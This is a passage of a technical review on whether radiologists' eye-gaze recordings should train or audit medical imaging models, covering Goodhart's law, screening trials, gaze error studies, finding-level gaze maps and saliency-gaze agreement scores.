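*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* reports that GazeX reproduces radiologists' inspection paths about as closely as radiologists reproduce each other's. Because its developers trained it to do this, the match is good evidence that the training worked, but much weaker evidence of how the model reaches a diagnosis. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping gaze data out of training and comparing the model's maps with clinicians' gaze only once the model is finished. Others doubt that the comparison is worth making, because a correct diagnosis helps the patient whichever part of the image the model used.

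### Keeping gaze out of training

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, trained three kinds of network on labels alone and compared their saliency maps with gaze maps for photographs of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They call gaze used this way a "genuine held-out ground truth reference", because the networks never saw it and any agreement must come from what they learned while sorting images. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used gaze in the same way in 2021. On one of their measures, Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another, which is informative because the network wasn't trained to copy gaze.

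Bayes' theorem shows why. Call a model "sound" if it relies on signs of disease. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of sound models match gaze without any gaze training, and 20% of models that use shortcuts do. A match then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by four, and a mismatch divides them by four. If gaze training raises both rates to 95%, a match doesn't change the odds. The training may also have raised the last ratio in the formula by producing more sound models, as its advocates hope, but the maps can no longer show whether it did.

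Testing the model on held-back gaze recordings doesn't solve this. The test shows whether the model has learned to match gaze on new images, but the doubt is about why it matches.

The general worry is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out how much damage to expect. The measure is $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the real goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the two. Here $M$ would be agreement with gaze, $G$ would be reliance on signs of disease, and $\xi$ would be everything else that makes maps match, such as a saliency method that favours the middle of the chest. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, each extra point of $M$ still brings half a point of $G$ on average, so pursuing the measure is inefficient but harmless. If very large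 discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the top scores come mostly from $\xi$, and among them a higher $M$ goes with a lower $G$. It is not known which case applies to saliency maps. Based on their work on brain MRI, Akter and colleagues recommend that researchers report separately what the training targeted, how well the map overlaps the tumour and what the model relies on.

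When a model that wasn't trained on gaze disagrees with radiologists' gaze, the auditor can investigate why. If the model's heatmap is bright over the shoulder, the auditor can hide the shoulder and see whether the diagnosis changes, or ask a second radiologist whether there is a fracture. Stefani and colleagues also compare models with each other, which helps narrow down the cause. If several different networks highlight an area that radiologists ignore, the training data are a more likely cause than the design of one network. The audit also needs a sensible definition of disagreement. On chest X-rays, one of their networks scored close to the maximum on two measures of similarity to gaze, while its correlation with gaze was close to zero.

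The case for keeping gaze out of training is an objection to using it both to train and to check the same model. None of these researchers argues that training on gaze is wrong in itself. Duan and colleagues, reviewing 41 studies, recommend gaze both as a training signal and as an "interpretability validator".

Using gaze only as a check is harder than it sounds. A developer who retrains a model until its maps look right, or builds fifty models and keeps the one that best matches gaze, has used gaze to shape the result. To keep gaze as a check, developers would have to fix faults by other means, such as cropping out metal tokens or balancing the number of sick patients from each hospital, and then run the audit again.

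### Radiologists miss things too

When a radiologist and a model focus on different parts of an image, an auditor still has to work out which of them is wrong. Breast screening makes this possible because many of the cancers that radiologists miss are found later. A cancer diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one is called an interval cancer.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. The first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 63.7% of the cancers. Two radiologists, with a third step to settle disagreements, caught 73.9%. If both readers were equally good, missed cancers independently, and could each call a woman back without the other's agreement, the pair would catch $1-0.363^2$, or 87%. Some of the shortfall will come from overruled correct suspicions, but some probably comes from both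 readers missing the same cancers. A second reader who makes different mistakes from the first would therefore be more useful than one who makes the same mistakes.

AI seems to make different mistakes from radiologists. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* uses screenings from the same region and years, with the AI's threshold set to catch as many cancers as the first reader.

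| Cancers flagged | First reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,252 | 1,166 |
| Interval cancers | 39 | 126 |
| Total | 1,291 | 1,292 |

The totals match by design, but the AI flagged three times as many interval cancers. Part of that gap comes from the definition, since a cancer counts as an interval cancer only if the radiologists did not detect it at screening. Any outside reader would have some of this advantage. Still, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a similar pattern. An AI system gave its highest score to 122 of 305 interval cancers, and was about as sensitive overall as the first reader when both cleared the same share of healthy women.

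The AI's score applies to the whole examination, so a high score could come from a harmless spot in the other breast rather than the tumour. Anyone who wants to count these cases as tumours the AI detected has to check where it found its evidence.

A more direct test is to have the AI work alongside radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Examinations with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This worked better than two radiologists alone.

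People who would judge models by results take this as a warning that a model trained to follow radiologists' eyes might also learn their oversights, and so add less when working with them. This is conjecture, since these studies didn't test gaze-trained models. The risk also depends on whether radiologists miss cancers because they never look at them or because they look and see nothing wrong.

### The knee pain that the grades left out

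The best-known example of a model finding something that experts had overlooked comes from *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021), which studied 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point scale. Radiologists grade the disease from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of the original gap. This could suggest that most of the gap came from factors outside the knee, such as stress.

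The team trained a CNN to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. On patients it hadn't seen, its predictions explained 43% of the racial gap. When the researchers trained it at four of the five recruitment sites and tested it at the fifth, its predictions explained 31% on average, compared with 7% for the grade. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it wasn't just detecting the patient's race. The link between its predictions and pain was as strong after the team controlled for 19 features that radiologists had scored, so the predictions drew on more than what radiologists already record.

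This could affect treatment. Among Black patients, 11% of knees had both severe pain and a severe grade, which would make them candidates for surgery. When the team used the network's score instead of the grade to label the same number of knees severe overall, the figure rose to 22%. This simulation did not show that the extra patients would benefit. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't say which features it was using.

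The study is a strong argument against treating expert opinion as the limit of what an image contains. A model trained to reproduce the grades would not have been rewarded for finding the signal they miss. The study is a weaker argument against matching gaze, because in the team's occlusion tests the most influential parts of the X-ray lay in and around the joint, where a radiologist would also look. The network seems to have found new information in a region that radiologists already examine. It also had some expert guidance, because the researchers trained it to predict the radiologists' 19 features alongside the pain score, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

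### A signal that nobody wanted

A year later, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed something more troubling in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Ordinary networks could learn to tell from an X-ray whether a patient identified as Asian, Black or white, which radiologists generally can't do. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 and stayed high at hospitals that had supplied no training data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* presents the knee and race results together as examples of networks finding links that people hadn't known about.

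Gichoya and colleagues tried hard to find the signal that networks use to predict a patient's race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone gave no more than 0.61. When they divided chest X-rays into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the full image. Hiding the areas highlighted by saliency maps lowered the AUC, but it was still at least 0.67. Networks could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

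A diagnostic model could use such a signal as a shortcut, for example by scoring patients from one group as healthier because the hospital had diagnosed them less often. As with the traces of the hospital in the pneumonia study, comparing saliency maps with gaze probably wouldn't reveal this. External validation might not reveal it either, because the signal for race works at every hospital where the team tested it, unlike a metal token, which stops being useful at a hospital that doesn't use it. An overall accuracy figure can also hide the problem, so Gichoya and colleagues call on developers to check performance separately by race, sex and age.

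They go beyond what their experiments showed when they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. They trained networks to recognise race, and acknowledge elsewhere that they established no new disparities. Each diagnostic model would need its own test to show whether it uses the signal. Later work suggests that the ability to recognise race varies with the type of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the groups.

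### Testing the outcome directly

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the most influential case for judging models by results in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Two of the three also worked on the race study. The paper argues that doctors can't tell from a heatmap whether the model is right about a particular patient. A heatmap marks a place but not the feature that mattered there, so doctors tend to fill the gap with the explanation they would have given themselves. Explanations may still help developers look for patterns across many images. For reassurance about a model's decisions, the paper recommends thorough validation on data from the training hospital and from elsewhere.

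Another option is to use the model's own confidence to flag likely errors. Confidence is calibrated if, among patients given an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80% have it. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that saliency added almost nothing to confidence as a warning of errors, and concluded that confidence "should anchor deployment monitoring". The paper's data also show how a validation study can mislead. One network moved from the NIH to Stanford still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above those without it, with an AUC over 0.82. But at the threshold chosen at the NIH, it caught less than 1% of these cases, down from 42%.

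The most direct evidence comes from trials that compare care with and without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the largest, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of mammography screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

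Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (the specificity). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant, but the confidence interval is too wide to support that. The evidence is firmer for the 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

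These conclusions didn't require knowing where the AI looked. But the results apply to a whole workflow, with one AI system, in one country, among moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The trial didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so it can't provide the check that Gichoya and colleagues ask for. It was also slow. The first women joined in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. By then, a developer could have replaced the software several times.

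### How advocates of gaze training can reply

Advocates of gaze training can accept that models should be judged by results and argue that theirs perform well. *GazeRIB* trained networks on chest X-rays with the unviewed areas blacked out, then tested them on 2,897 complete X-rays from a separate group of patients. Using the combined gaze of three, five or eight readers improved the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by between 5 and 7.5 percentage points. No single reader's gaze produced a statistically significant gain on this test. Combining readers also partly addresses the worry about inherited oversights, since one reader may look at what another skips. However, the benefit depended on which patients the researchers tested, and all the gaze data came from just 80 X-rays.

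They can also point out that gaze contains information beyond the location of the disease. In *GazeXPErT*, a network outlined tumours on PET/CT scans more accurately when it received the reader's gaze as an extra input, although readers spent less than 8% of their time looking at tumours. They spent most of the rest searching the body for supporting clues. The network needed a reader's gaze for every scan, so the result shows that gaze is informative but doesn't show that a model trained on it will do better without a reader's gaze.

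A similar approach may work without training on gaze. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to move a cursor over the parts of a chest X-ray they were considering while they explained their reasoning. When given these traces as hints, vision-language models recovered findings they had missed and invented fewer. However, a cursor records deliberate pointing, not gaze, and results that rely on hints from someone who has already read the image don't show what the model would find unaided. The team also trained a model to predict, from the image alone, where radiologists would disagree with one another or with an AI. This matters for audits because a mismatch is weaker evidence of a fault when radiologists disagree about the image.

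An outcome trial may show that a system helps on average, but it can't settle whether a radiologist should believe the system about a particular patient's scan. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* proposes GazeX for use at this stage, with the radiologist checking and editing its findings before anything enters the report. The locations it gives could speed up that check regardless of how the model reached its answer, but they would help less when the model has missed something, because it would give no location to check.

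### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments can answer:

- **Does gaze record the evidence an expert uses?** Both gaze training and gaze audits assume that it does, at least roughly. If radiologists often look straight at a cancer without recognising it, both lose some of their value.
- **Can a score tell real agreement from two maps that are both brightest over the lungs?** An audit that a vague blob can pass won't catch much.
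- **Does a saliency map show what changes the model's output?** If it doesn't, auditors will chase false alarms, and gaze training may change the map while leaving the diagnosis as it was.
- **Does gaze training make diagnoses more accurate, especially at new hospitals?** If so, people who judge by results have a reason to use it, whatever the maps look like.
- **When training improves the match, does the model give up its shortcuts?** Advocates of gaze training expect that it will. Those who want gaze kept for audits reply that the match itself can't show it.
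- **How often does a model respond to the wrong feature in the right place?** The more common this is, the less a match with gaze can reassure anyone.
- **Do saliency maps help clinicians notice when a model is wrong?** GazeX's developers are counting on a version of this, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam expect heatmaps to give false reassurance instead.

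## Whether gaze records the evidence an expert uses

A fixation shows that someone's eyes were pointing at a spot. Gaze training and gaze audits both assume that the person also took evidence from that spot and used it. Missed cancers are a good test of this assumption, because the radiologist didn't act on the evidence and an eye tracker can show whether they looked at it.

### Looking at a nodule and missing it

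Kundel, Nodine and Carmody ran a test of this kind in 1978. Clinicians searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancer, and the researchers sorted the missed nodules according to the clinicians' eye movements. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the cut-offs they used and the results.

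| Kind of error | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition | Rested there for less than 600 milliseconds | about 25% |
| Decision | Rested there for longer than that | about 45% |

The idea is that a nodule missed after a short look never stood out from the tissue around it, while a clinician who looked for longer noticed something and dismissed it. Either way, the clinicians had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

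The 600-millisecond cut-off is less reliable than that total. Other researchers have set it at 1,000 milliseconds, which would turn a miss after an 800-millisecond look from a decision error into a recognition error. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in images with several targets, objects to any single cut-off because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Brunyé and colleagues add that a long look can mean the reader is struggling to identify what they are looking at.

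Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found a more extreme result. They tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists reading 45 chest X-rays, and the radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed. They looked at missed nodules for an average of 3.1 seconds, about half as long as at the nodules they reported, and 65% of the misses followed more than a second of looking. Poor visibility doesn't seem to explain the misses, because across a larger set of 81 nodules and seven readers, the missed nodules were about as large, sharp and bright against their background as the others.

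Their timings also show that a long look, which appears as a bright spot on a gaze map, is good evidence that something caught the reader's attention but poor evidence of disease. When the radiologists correctly decided that an area held no nodule, they took less than a second 80% of the time. When they reported a nodule, they looked for more than a second nearly 80% of the time, whether or not a nodule was there. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, finds that readers look longest at false alarms.

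The kind of error the radiologist made matters a lot for a model trained on gaze. After a search error, the gaze map is dark over the cancer. A mask would hide the cancer from the model, and a penalty on sensitivity outside the viewed area would teach the model to ignore it. After a decision error, the map is bright over the cancer, so gaze directs the model to the right place. But if the training label comes from the radiologist's report, the model learns to treat the cancer as normal. The same recording could be very useful with a label from a biopsy or a later scan.

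The mix of errors also varies with the type of scan. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are the most common kind on chest X-rays but were relatively rare in a study of lung CT, where overlapping tissue doesn't hide the nodule. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, most errors were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. A rule for interpreting dwell time on X-rays may therefore fail on other scans.

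### The gorilla in the lung scan

In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe showed that experts can look at something large and odd without noticing it. They asked 24 radiologists to find nodules in five lung CTs, each a stack of hundreds of slices. The last CT included a picture of a gorilla that faded in and out over five slices. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, as *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts, and 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't report it. Twelve of those 20 had looked directly at it.

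Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, apply Kundel's categories to these misses. The radiologists spent nearly six seconds on the slices with the gorilla but only 329 milliseconds, on average, on the gorilla itself, which suggests recognition errors. "Search error" would be the stricter label for the eight who never looked straight at it. Wu and Wolfe attribute the misses to the radiologists searching for small, round, white things, when the gorilla was not small, round or white.

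Radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, whereas a reader checking for pneumonia knows that the patient might also have cancer. This is a fair objection to using the experiment as a model of everyday misses. Wu and Wolfe's group tried a version without the surprise, in which untrained volunteers searched for three specific pictures and for anything in three broad categories, such as animals or fruit. The volunteers missed over 30% of the items in the broad categories, even though they knew to look for them. The researchers didn't track the volunteers' eyes, so we don't know whether they looked at the items they missed.

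Expertise may make this kind of blindness worse. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. The researchers interpret this as a sign of skill, because experts filter out what is irrelevant to the task. If this is right, what experts notice when they look at a spot depends on what they are looking for. Gaze recorded during a search for nodules would then be a doubtful guide to finding a fracture, even if the reader's eyes passed over one.

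### Seeing without looking

Radiologists also use evidence they never look at directly. In work by Kundel and colleagues on faint lung nodules, the most effective field of view had a radius of 3.5 degrees around the point of gaze. A REFLACX gaze map draws each fixation as a blob with a spread of one degree, so 3.5 degrees from the centre its brightness is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{3.5^2}{2}\right)\approx 0.002$$

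or 0.2% of the peak. The blob was only ever meant to show the uncertainty of the eye tracker. Anyone who treats the dark parts of the map as unseen is making a further assumption, and it is wrong over much of that 3.5-degree circle.

How far from the point of gaze useful vision extends depends on the target. Wu and Wolfe describe a test in which images were shown for 300 milliseconds and detection of nodules fell by half when the nodules were five degrees from the point of gaze. Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, report that experts detected some nodules 15 degrees away. They also report that experts detected 70% of abnormalities on chest films shown for a fifth of a second, which is too short for the eyes to move to the abnormality.

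In CT, the radius chosen for the field of view strongly affects how much of the scan a radiologist appears to have searched. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* compares two studies of lung scans, in which radiologists covered 69% and about 27% of the lung, and suggests that different assumptions about the field of view could explain the gap. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* uses a circle 2.5 degrees across instead of the usual five, so each fixation counts as covering a quarter of the usual area.

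The study with the 27% figure also contains some of the best evidence in favour of gaze. Of its 992 correct detections, 990 were of nodules within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Peripheral vision may have guided the eyes there, but a gaze map will still nearly always include the right place for small nodules that a radiologist reports. It is much less informative about tissue that the radiologist didn't look at and didn't report.

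Some evidence has no specific location in the image. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 breast specialists 200 single-breast mammograms for half a second each and asked them to rate how abnormal each one seemed. The median AUC was 0.81 for telling cancers from normal images, 0.64 for the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, and 0.56 for mammograms taken before any visible sign of a cancer that developed later. The last signal is weak, but 20 of the 23 specialists scored above chance on it.

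In earlier experiments by Evans and colleagues, radiologists who could classify briefly shown mammograms did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. They seem to have been responding to the texture of the whole breast. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference between a half-second view and unlimited viewing. A gaze map can't represent a signal spread across the whole breast, and a model that learned it might produce a diffuse saliency map that an auditor would mark down for matching no fixation.

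It is less certain how much radiologists rely on first impressions in ordinary work. Sheridan and Reingold discuss an experiment in which readers saw a brief preview of the image and then searched it only through a small moving window. The preview didn't give experts the advantage that the theory predicts. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that experts may use the overall impression throughout the search, not only at the start.

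### Separating one finding from the rest of the reading

Even when radiologists do use what they look at, a gaze map of the whole reading doesn't show which finding each look was for. Clinicians often look at an area to rule something out. Brunyé and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who has found mildly abnormal cells in a breast biopsy and keeps searching to exclude invasive cancer. The gaze map doesn't distinguish the area that settled the diagnosis from the areas the pathologist checked and cleared.

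Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, measured how much this matters, using the REFLACX recordings. For each finding in a report, they built a gaze map from the radiologist's fixations and compared it with the ellipses that mark the finding. The maps use the recording and the words of the report but not the X-ray itself. The formula is the one for an ordinary gaze map, except that weights chosen for the finding replace the durations:

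$$G_c(p)=\sum_i a_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-f_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad a_i\propto d_i\,T_i\,A_c(f_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the duration of fixation $i$. $T_i$ is 1 if the fixation falls in a window from shortly before the radiologist starts the sentence naming finding $c$ to the end of that sentence, and 0 otherwise. $A_c(f_i)$ is an anatomical prior, the share of training examples of the finding whose marks cover the fixated point. If the sentence contains "left" or "upper", the prior excludes the other half of the image. Suppose two fixations fall in the window, one of 600 milliseconds where the prior is 0.1 and one of 300 milliseconds where it is 0.6. Multiplying duration by prior gives 60 and 180, so the shorter fixation gets three quarters of the weight.

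The team also trained a small network to choose the weights. It describes each fixation by its position, duration, speed and timing relative to the sentence, and turns this into a key, $k_i$. It turns the name of the finding and ten indicators taken from the sentence, such as "left" or "severe", into a query, $q$. The weights then come from the attention formula used in transformers:

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q/4)}{\sum_j\exp(k_j\cdot q/4)},\qquad L=-\log\sum_{i\in E}a_i-0.01\,H(a)$$

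Training lowers $L$ by moving weight onto fixations inside the marked region $E$. The entropy $H(a)$ is larger when the weight is spread out, so the last term discourages the network from putting all the weight on one fixation.

Lee and colleagues tested the maps on 987 findings in 398 patients whose recordings they had kept out of training. In the table, "peak inside" is how often the map's brightest point falls inside the marked region, and "overlap" is the area the map and the region share as a fraction of their combined area.

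| How the map is made | Peak inside | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All fixations, weighted by duration | 0.406 | 0.201 |
| Anatomical prior alone, no gaze | 0.504 | 0.274 |
| Time window from 1.5 seconds before the sentence | 0.621 | 0.277 |
| Fixations weighted by the prior | 0.672 | 0.306 |
| The same, with direction words | 0.718 | 0.341 |
| Fixations weighted by prior and time window | 0.753 | 0.320 |
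| Prior, direction words and 1.5-second window | 0.792 | 0.344 |
| Prior, direction words and 3-second window | 0.789 | 0.355 |
| Learned weights | 0.825 | 0.358 |

The top two rows show that the brightest point of the whole-reading map missed the finding about 60% of the time, and that a map marking where the disease usually occurs, without using the patient's recording, did better. A model trained to match whole-reading gaze is therefore learning a target that is often wrong about any one finding. Neves, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 studies in *Shedding light on ai in radiology* and attribute some of the field's contradictory results to differences in how researchers process gaze. These scores make that explanation plausible.

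The rest of the table is more encouraging, and a further test suggests that the gain doesn't come only from anatomy. When Lee and colleagues replaced each recording with recordings from other patients who had the same finding, described with the same location words, the share of peaks inside the region fell by 0.282. The original recordings therefore contained information about the individual patient's disease. Part of the drop will come from small differences in where the patients' lesions were, but a lesion's exact location is also information about the patient.

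Learned weighting added little to the hand-made rules. It raised peak accuracy by 0.035 over the 3-second version (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.063) and barely changed the overlap. When each patient counted equally, however many findings they had, the difference in peak accuracy was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). With a tenth of the training patients, the network did slightly worse than the rules. A version with only four location words did slightly better than the full one, at 0.837.

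Scrambling the fixations' positions before the network weighted them cut its score to 0.553, while scrambling their timing, duration and speed cut it to 0.683. So the network depends heavily on where each fixation fell, and some of what it learned is probably anatomy. Both the network and the prior also had to learn from expert marks. This weakens the argument that gaze is a cheap replacement for marks, though marks on some patients' images might help to interpret gaze on many others. Nobody has yet tested whether these maps make better training targets.

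The test covers only findings that the radiologist reported, so it can't show what happens when a radiologist misses disease or looks at something and rules it out. It also uses a time window partly because people tend to look at ordinary objects just before naming them. But a radiologist who decided early on that the lung was collapsed might look back at it to describe it. The window would then include that later look and miss the one that led to the decision.

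### Inferring what the radiologist was looking for

RadGazeIntent, the system in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (July 2025), tries to infer which finding the radiologist was checking for at each fixation. It takes the X-ray and the sequence of fixations, and for each fixation outputs a confidence score for each of 13 findings. A transformer combines fine image detail from the fixated point with a coarse view of the whole image. To score a fixation, the system uses only that fixation and the ones before it, so in principle it could run while the radiologist is reading.

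The difficulty is that nobody recorded what the radiologists were looking for. The researchers built the answers from the timing of the dictation, in three versions:

- If radiologists work through a checklist, each finding has its own start and end time, and the fixations in between belong to it.
- If they search for everything at once, every fixation before the end of a sentence counts towards the finding in that sentence.
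- If they begin with an overview, the fixations in the first second count towards every finding, and the rest follow the checklist rule.

RadGazeIntent's F1 scores were between 67% and 72% across the three versions and the two datasets, EyeGaze and REFLACX, four to six points ahead of the next-best system. But the three versions label fixations according to different assumptions about what the radiologist was doing, and the system scored about equally well on all of them. A high score therefore shows that the system can reproduce a labelling rule, but not which rule describes radiologists, or whether any of them does. The system also receives the X-ray, so when a rule assigns most fixations to whatever the report mentions later, recognising the disease in the image would account for much of the score, even if the system had learned nothing about how the radiologist searched. The paper acknowledges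 that intention can't be observed directly in such data, and that some fixations may not serve any one finding.

### Whose gaze?

Expert gaze varies, though writing about it can make it sound uniform. Wu and Wolfe note that scan paths tend to differ substantially each time someone views an image. In the CT study with the gorilla, radiologists fell roughly into two groups. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through the slices, while "scanners" looked around each slice and scrolled slowly. There isn't enough evidence to recommend either approach. Asking people to correct their gaze recordings afterwards wouldn't help much, because volunteers in another experiment remembered their own fixations no better than they could guess a stranger's.

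Across the studies that Sheridan and Reingold review, experts usually make fewer fixations than trainees, reach the abnormality sooner and spend a larger share of their time on it. Wu and Wolfe describe looking at less of the image as a hallmark of growing expertise, since experts learn where disease can't be. A trainee's recording would therefore make a noisier target than an expert's.

Job titles, however, are only a rough guide to expertise. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (Alexander, Waite and colleagues, 2026), 26 people searched 148 chest X-rays for a nodule, and some trainee radiologists did better than some fully qualified ones. The most accurate readers looked at more of the image, the opposite of the usual pattern. The task may explain this, since every image contained a nodule and everyone had to give an answer, which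 rewarded people who kept searching. The least accurate group tended to guess after about eight seconds.

The same study also measured microsaccades, which are mostly involuntary eye movements of less than one degree that gaze maps leave out. When readers found the nodule, they made more microsaccades per fixation on the nodule than elsewhere, even when the researchers compared fixations of equal length. When readers missed the nodule, they showed no such difference. Two fixations that look identical on a gaze map may therefore differ in a way linked to whether the reader recognised what was there.

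The expert gaze used for training usually reflects the habits of the particular readers who were recorded. EyeGaze contains recordings from one radiologist. In the main part of REFLACX, only one person read each image, and the released files don't include the reader's identity, so Lee and colleagues couldn't test whether their weights would work for a new reader. Pooling gaze from several readers, as *GazeRIB* did, should reduce the influence of individual habits, but it won't remove mistakes that the readers share.

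### Which uses of gaze hold up

Gaze is most reliable for locating something the radiologist reported, provided that timing and the words of the report link it to that finding. Systems such as EGMA and CoGaze, which match each spoken sentence to the gaze that accompanied it, therefore use gaze more reliably than methods that use one gaze map for the whole reading. A single map is less of a problem when the radiologist has only one question to answer, as in Wang and colleagues' study, where radiologists graded arthritis in a knee.

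Using gaze to tell a model what to ignore is much harder to defend. A radiologist may have cleared an unviewed area using peripheral vision or missed a cancer there, and the gaze recording looks the same in both cases. Strict masks and penalties on everything outside the viewed area treat both as irrelevant. Radiologists may look directly at only a quarter of the tissue in lung CT, so these methods could mask or penalize most of the lung.

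When a model highlights a spot where no radiologist looked, auditors have good reason to run an occlusion test or ask for a second opinion, but not to fail the model. A match with a gaze map of the whole reading is only weakly reassuring, because that map also covers healthy tissue that the radiologist inspected and dismissed. Auditors would do better to compare the areas the model highlights for one diagnosis with the radiologist's gaze for that finding, and to also collect spoken comments or marks. Brunyé and colleagues recommend such evidence to establish whether a reader recognised what they were looking at.

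Spots that a radiologist looks at for a long time but doesn't report may still be useful. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski found that radiologists did better after being shown the spots they had looked at for a long time, though Wu and Wolfe note that eye-movement feedback hasn't helped in some other settings. An AI system could re-examine those spots with a model trained on confirmed diagnoses, which would use where the radiologist looked without copying what the radiologist decided.

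## How agreement between a saliency map and gaze is measured

Researchers use a single score to measure how closely a saliency map matches a gaze map. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same two saliency maps differently. On most of them, a map can also score well by being bright over the middle of the chest, whatever the X-ray shows.

### The scores on an image with four patches

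This example uses an invented image with four patches so that readers can do the calculations by hand. The gaze row gives the number of fixations one radiologist made on each patch. Average gaze is where radiologists look on a typical image, so it doesn't depend on this one.

| Map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second reader | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
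| Model's saliency map | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average gaze | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation measures whether two maps are bright and dark in the same places:

$$\rho(S,G)=\frac{\sum_p (S_p-\bar S)(G_p-\bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (S_p-\bar S)^2\,\sum_p (G_p-\bar G)^2}}$$

$S_p$ and $G_p$ are the values of the saliency map and the gaze map at patch $p$, and the bars denote each map's mean, which is 2.5 for all four maps in this example. The gaze map's differences from the mean are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the saliency map's are 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Multiplying the two differences at each patch and summing the products gives 3. The denominator is 5, so the correlation is 0.6. For the second reader, it is 4/5, or 0.8. A bright patch the reader ignored lowers the correlation as much as a dark patch the reader looked at.

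Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) is a close relative that uses the fixations themselves instead of a blurred gaze map. It rescales the saliency map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averages the values at the fixated points:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(f_i)-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

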